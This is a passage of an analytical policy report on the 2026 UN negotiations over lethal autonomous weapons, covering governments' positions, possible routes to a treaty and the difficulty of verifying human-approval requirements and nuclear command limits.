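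Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee of the Review Conference, proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, leading to a draft protocol. Seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days and a draft by the end of 2027. The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument in a working paper of 4 November, according to a Newsweek report summarised in Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*.

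The conference ran from 16 November until shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Members gave the expert group two years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately stalled, while the American delegates had sought a text everyone could accept.

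The experts can write the same clauses whether they are "elaborating" or "negotiating", but Schialer's mandate would have committed them to drafting a protocol. Without that commitment, opponents of binding rules can wait until 2028 to object. The path to a binding instrument is still open, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said, but adopting one by consensus requires the agreement of governments that voted against negotiations in October.

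### What governments want

Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand want to negotiate binding rules. Austria fears that differing national interpretations will undermine humanitarian law, and New Zealand argues that a treaty would last longer than a political commitment. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument but would accept one that combines binding rules with political commitments. This combination could resolve the deadlock by putting the agreed prohibitions in a protocol and the detailed testing standards in guidance that experts can update.

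The US paper argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than treaties, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. It adds that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for states that join and states that don't. The argument about speed is sound for technical standards, but the one about separate regimes is weaker, because Additional Protocol I has divided states in this way for decades and American forces still fight alongside allies that have ratified it.

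Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but would let each state decide what form it takes, so an army could satisfy a rule requiring human control with whatever procedure it already uses.

China's position is less clear. In 2016 it supported a binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers, and in 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. In September 2026 it supported developing rules within the CCW and a mandate that everyone can accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. The narrow definition in its 2022 paper would let it support a ban without giving up many weapons. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, calls China's position strategically ambiguous and notes that its armed forces are buying AI to identify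 and strike targets.

India supports further structured discussion in the CCW and opposes parallel talks elsewhere. Its delegate said that states live in different "security realities", and that rules should not hold back legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. Neither India nor China was among the five states that voted no in October.

Israel did vote no. In earlier CCW meetings it argued that humanitarian law is sufficient and that autonomy can make attacks more precise.

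News reports differ on France and Germany. The Guardian listed both among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, while NPR counted them among at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The two countries' September statements, recorded in a United Nations transcript, don't fully support either account. France said that the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations" but that it would work towards one that everyone could accept. Germany asked for work on a "meaningful instrument" and didn't say whether it should be binding. A campaigner could fairly cite France as open to negotiations, but neither government firmly supported or opposed a treaty in these statements.

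### Routes to an agreement

A CCW protocol would have the widest participation, but it could contain only what the least willing member accepts. In September, Panama raised a way to start negotiations without consensus. Article 8 of the CCW lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol. Of the 128 members, 70 support negotiations, so they may already have enough votes to call one. The conference would still have to adopt a text, and opponents would insist on doing that by consensus.

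Governments can also work outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel landmines. Canada invited willing states to write the ban, and they signed it 14 months later, in 1997. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not. The ban may still have influenced them. NPR reports that the United States gradually stopped deploying anti-personnel mines and reduced its stockpile. But in 2024 the United States sent such mines to Ukraine, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states began leaving the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty without the major powers can change behaviour, but members may leave if they decide they need the weapon.

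States can get around a veto by taking a text to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by majority vote. This is the most useful precedent if the experts nearly finish an instrument in 2028 and only a few states object. However, a stronger text can lead the states it most concerns to stay out. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the Assembly's 2017 negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban and have never joined the treaty.

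Voluntary declarations are the quickest agreements to reach. The United States launched its 2023 political declaration on military AI nine months after proposing it, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls for legal reviews, testing and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but has no means of enforcement. A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023. China endorsed the joint statement there but not the 2024 Blueprint for Action, which the United States endorsed. At the third summit, in Spain in early 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused.

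That refusal weakens the American case for voluntary rules. A non-binding text is supposed to attract major powers because they would be committing to less, but the United States turned one down months before it proposed another in Geneva.

| Route | Speed | Content | Major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | 2028 at the earliest | What every member will accept | In the talks, but free not to join |
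| Treaty among willing states | 14 months for landmines | Can include firm bans | Most would probably stay out |
| General Assembly | Months or years, once a majority agrees | Can include firm bans or rescue a blocked text | Can vote no but cannot block it |
| Voluntary declaration | Under a year | General principles | The United States joined in 2023 and 2024 and China in 2023; neither joined in 2026 |

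### Why a software change is hard to detect

Suppose a drone's onboard computer recognises military vehicles, sends a picture of each one to an operator, and waits for her approval before attacking. Engineers could remove the approval step by changing a few lines of code, then load the new version onto a thousand drones overnight without changing how they look.

Arms inspectors have traditionally counted large objects such as missiles and bombers. The 1979 SALT II treaty required visible differences between some bombers that carried cruise missiles and those that did not. But autonomy has no reliable visible sign. A drone with no radio or fibre-optic link must attack without supervision, but the presence of a link doesn't prove that anyone uses it.

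The CCW definition makes this harder. If "capable" includes functions that a quick update could add, many remotely operated drones already count as autonomous weapons, and governments will resist declaring them. If it includes only what the installed software can do, an update can bring a drone under the definition or remove it within minutes.

Türkiye also insisted that nothing in the experts' text requires states to share source code or training data. Other states will probably take the same view, because an enemy who knows how a weapon recognises targets can learn to deceive it. Inspectors therefore need methods that reveal less about how a weapon works.

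| Measure | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | That the drones sampled carry declared software that day | What the army loads tomorrow |
| Logs | Who approved an attack, and whether anyone later altered the record | Attacks that nobody logged |
| Demonstration | That the approval step works | That the drone has no other mode |
| Notification | What a government says it has fielded or changed | Whether the declaration is complete |
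| Hotline | A government's explanation of an incident | Whether the explanation is true |

Inspectors could compare software without reading it by using a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the program that changes if anyone alters the program. In an invented case, an army has secretly altered 50 of its 1,000 drones, and inspectors check 50 at random. The chance that they find at least one altered drone is

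1 − (950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 901/951) ≈ 0.93,

or about 93 percent. If the army altered only five drones, the chance falls to about 23 percent. If crews can reload the declared software in an hour and inspectors give a day's notice, the chance is close to zero however many drones they check. A matching fingerprint also proves only that the software is the declared version, so somebody must first establish that this version waits for approval.

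Designers could move the approval step into hardware, using a separate circuit that arms the warhead only after receiving a coded signal from outside the drone. Inspectors could examine that circuit without seeing the targeting model. But a computer at the ground station could send the signal automatically, so inspectors would have to inspect the station too. Armies would also object that jamming the signal would disable every drone.

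Logs are most useful after a suspicious attack. An army could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log with a neutral body and keep the log secret. If investigators later asked for the records of one strike, they could check whether anyone had altered them, but not whether the army had flown other drones without logging or whether the officer who pressed "approve" had looked at the picture. When the experts cut traceability from their text, they also removed the most obvious basis for asking states to keep such records.

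Opponents also examine each other's weapons without permission. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a captured Russian drone, the V2U, carried a commercial Nvidia computer and could search for targets on its own. Wreckage can reveal a capability that a government has denied, but usually only after the weapon has been used.

Notifications and hotlines are better at keeping an accident from becoming a war. If a patrol drone mistakenly fires on a foreign ship, the drone's owner can call within minutes, admit the fault and recall its other drones. The ship's government doesn't have to trust the explanation completely, because it can watch whether the drones leave. The United States has proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to these weapons, and India wants similar discussions, so exchanging information is a realistic first step even without a treaty.

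### Verifying limits on nuclear command

Governments are even less likely to open nuclear command systems to inspection, because an enemy could learn from the code that interprets warning data how to blind or deceive the system. Officers could show foreign visitors two people authenticating a launch order, but they could not prove that there is no other circuit that can launch without those two people. Outsiders still can't confirm how Perimeter works, about four decades after it entered service.

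States can verify some of the conditions in which launch software operates. If a country stores warheads away from its missiles, inspectors can check that the missiles are empty. An automatic launch system could not then start a nuclear attack until crews had mounted the warheads, which might take hours or days. Countries that rely on launching quickly would refuse this arrangement, but for others it is a stronger safeguard than a promise about software.

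Launch notifications reduce false alarms whether a person or a model interprets the sensor data. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to tell each other at least 24 hours before test launches of long-range missiles. In January 1995 Norway told Russia before launching a research rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, and the alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin. A modern agreement should therefore require governments to pass each notice directly to warning crews and enter it into any model that interprets the data.

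A hotline is of limited use in a nuclear crisis, because a government that had launched an attack would deny it. It is more useful when the caller can give information that the other side can check, such as the planned path of a test rocket, or when a government has launched a single missile by accident and wants to warn the target.

### Does unverified restraint help rivals?

Officials who oppose limits on autonomous weapons can argue that an army that obeys them would be at a disadvantage against an enemy that secretly cheats. Where both armies jam radio links, an army that obeys a supervision rule must hold back its drones when the signal fails, while an enemy that has secretly removed the approval step can keep attacking. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention gives this argument some support, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons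 programme while it was a member.

The strength of the argument depends on how much an army loses if only its enemy cheats. Let G be a country's gain if both sides keep an agreement, L its loss if it alone keeps it, and p the probability that the rival complies. Compared with having no agreement, joining pays when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (L + G).

The country needs to be more than 75 percent confident in its rival if the possible loss is three times the gain, but 25 percent is enough if the loss is a third of the gain. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows why a single answer for all autonomous weapons would be a mistake.

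An army loses little by following a rule that requires it to test its weapons, since it needs weapons that work. It might also lose little today under a ban on autonomous weapons that target people if, as the ICRC believes, armies mostly use autonomous weapons against objects. A rule that every drone must have a supervisor could put a compliant army at a serious disadvantage on a front where communications are jammed. The Biological Weapons Convention required little sacrifice from the United States, which had given up biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty, partly because it saw little military use for them when it had nuclear weapons. Soviet cheating was dangerous, but it did not lead the United States to rebuild its own biological arsenal.

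Refusing any agreement is also risky. If each army expects the other to remove human approval, both have a reason to do it first and to shorten their tests. They could end up with less reliable weapons and no lasting advantage. Supporters of a race to deploy can reply that the first army to do so might win before the other catches up. That is plausible in a short war but less so in a long one, where each side captures and copies the other's drones.

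Negotiators can reduce how much a complying state loses when another state cheats. The December 2025 draft would have let states keep small numbers of otherwise forbidden weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, as the GGE on LAWS text provides. A treaty could also let a member suspend a particular limit after an enemy breaks it. That would make joining safer, but a government could invent a violation to justify a suspension. The treaty should therefore require the government to make its evidence public, such as a captured drone, and should never allow it to suspend the duty to protect civilians.

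Governments can accept rules on testing, legal review and the targeting of people without inspections, because a country gains least by cheating on these. It would gain more by breaking a strict duty to supervise every attack, so an army that expects heavy jamming would reasonably ask for surprise inspections before accepting that duty, and for an exception covering military vehicles in areas without civilians.
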